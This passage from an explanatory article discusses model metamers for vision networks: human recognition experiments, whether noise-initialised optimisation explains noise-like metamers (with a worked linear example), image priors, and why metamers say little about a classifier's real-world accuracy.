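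"Invariant" has a looser meaning here than it does for metamers. In the pixel experiment, the unit's activation dropped by 34% on average, and the search does not constrain the other 999 scores. An image could therefore keep a high score for "cup" but score even higher for "teapot".

Twenty-five people then named images from 12 categories after seeing each for 50 milliseconds. They did better with images from the robust network than with images from the ordinary one, in line with the metamer results. The robust network's images became harder to recognise as the researchers targeted later layers, while the ordinary network's late-layer images were easier to recognise than its others, so the gap between the two networks narrowed with depth. Images from a network given another form of adversarial training, which limits the largest change to any pixel instead of the total change, did not show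 this decline when other networks classified them.

Tausani and colleagues say that metamers stay in a much narrower neighbourhood of the reference than the images their own method generates, and that the two methods show different trends with depth. A network can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. Anyone who reports that a network's invariances are human-like should say which kind of images they tested.

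Both methods start with a network and bring in people afterwards. MAME (Multidimensional Adaptive Metamer Exploration), published in 2026, includes people in the search and adapts its images to their responses during the experiment. This partly avoids the need for access to the brain's activations, because MAME uses only a person's answers to explore what they fail to notice. The same images could then be shown to a classifier to test whether its output stays as steady as the person's responses.

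### Is the optimiser to blame?

The most serious doubt about noise-like metamers is that they may look like noise because the synthesis starts from noise. Each photograph has a vast number of metamers at a late layer, including the photograph itself. The optimiser returns only one of them, and it has no image prior, which would favour images that resemble photographs.

For a simple layer we can work out how much of the start survives. Suppose the activations are weighted sums of the pixels, A = Wx, and the optimiser reduces the squared difference ‖Wx′ − A‖². The gradient is

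2Wᵀ(Wx′ − A)

which is always a combination of the patterns in W that the layer responds to. The optimiser never touches anything the layer ignores. Take a layer that only adds two pixels, and a reference of (3, 1), which sums to 4. Starting from (0, 2), the optimiser raises both pixels equally until they reach (1, 3). In the reference the first pixel is brighter by 2. In the metamer it is darker by 2, exactly as it was at the start. Starting from (2, 0) would have led to (3, 1), a perfect copy.

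The objection is right that the graininess of a late-layer metamer comes largely from its starting noise. But the layer still produces the same activation for (1, 3) and (3, 1). If a network shared people's invariances, people would recognise every match, whatever image the search started from. Feather and colleagues started from noise because it doesn't favour any category, and they left out a prior because a good enough one would add a leopard that the network's activations had not specified.

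They also tested a prior on an ordinary AlexNet's metamers, penalising abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and extreme pixel values. People recognised more of the metamers made with these penalties, but still fewer than those made without penalties from an adversarially trained AlexNet, and far fewer than photographs. The penalties also made it harder to match the activations. With the strongest smoothing, only 2 of 400 metamers from an early layer passed the activation check.

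Stretch-and-Squeeze provides independent support because its generator learned from natural images and so has a much stronger prior. The images it generated for the ordinary network lacked the usual fine noise, but people still found them harder to name than those generated for the robust network. The invertible network addresses the other half of the objection, since running it backwards uses neither an optimiser nor a noisy start.

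An incomplete match could also explain why people fail to recognise a metamer. If the relative difference is 0.1, the unmatched part holds 1% of the activations' energy, and some of what makes a leopard visible could be in that 1%. Feather and colleagues found that the matches were generally close, with correlations near 1, and that the remaining variation in their quality did not predict which metamers people recognised. Running the optimiser in other ways changed how the metamers looked, but people still recognised them poorly.

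The objection is stronger against comparisons between networks. Feather and colleagues concede that the synthesis doesn't sample a network's metamers evenly, so one network could score worse than another because its metamers are easier to reach from noise rather than because it has more unrecognisable ones. They know of no reason to expect this but can't exclude it. Starting from several kinds of image would help, since the starting image could matter as much here as it did for Broderick and colleagues' synthetic images.

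### What metamers add to an accuracy test

Metamers can show which layer of a network loses information that people rely on, whereas an accuracy test only measures how often the network gives the right label. If people recognise a network's metamers up to the third block but not from the fourth onward, the loss probably occurs in the fourth block. The method also works for networks trained without labels, and unlike a blurring or shuffling test, it doesn't require the tester to guess in advance which property the network ignores.

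Metamers are informative only about a network that already does the task, such as naming animals. A network that simply copied its input would pass the test perfectly, because its only metamer for any photograph is the photograph itself, but it could not name animals.

Metamers are also a poor guide to how often a classifier will be wrong in use. Each one takes thousands of steps to make, all aimed at one layer of one network, and a camera would practically never produce it. A network could classify thousands of noise images as "leopard" and still label every real leopard correctly. Feather and colleagues looked for a link between how recognisable a model's metamers were and how accurate the model was on less artificial images, such as corrupted photographs, line drawings and silhouettes. On two standard collections, the correlations were −0.16 and −0.17, and neither was significant.

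A model can treat images alike when people do not because many different functions fit the same training photographs. These functions can give the same output for every ordinary photograph of a leopard and completely different outputs for noise. To estimate errors on real photographs, a tester would have to translate the discovered invariance into scenes a camera could record. For example, if a network's metamers keep the rosettes but lose the legs and head, the tester would next collect photographs of leopard-print coats and cushions and count how many the network classifies as leopards.
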